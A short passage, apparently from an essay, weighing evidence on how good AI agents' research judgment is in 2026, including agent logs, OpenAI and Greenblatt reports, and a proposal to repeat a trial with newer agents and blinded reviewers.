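The logs are stronger evidence than the verdicts because they show agents making the same kinds of mistake on two projects over several days. They are consistent with what OpenAI's researchers report about choosing directions and what Greenblatt saw when he asked an AI to improve a piece of AI research. All three are evidence of how good AI's judgment is in 2026. To learn how fast that judgment is improving, Kirgis and colleagues would have to repeat the trial with newer agents, new unpublished papers,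 and reviewers who don't know which papers an AI wrote.
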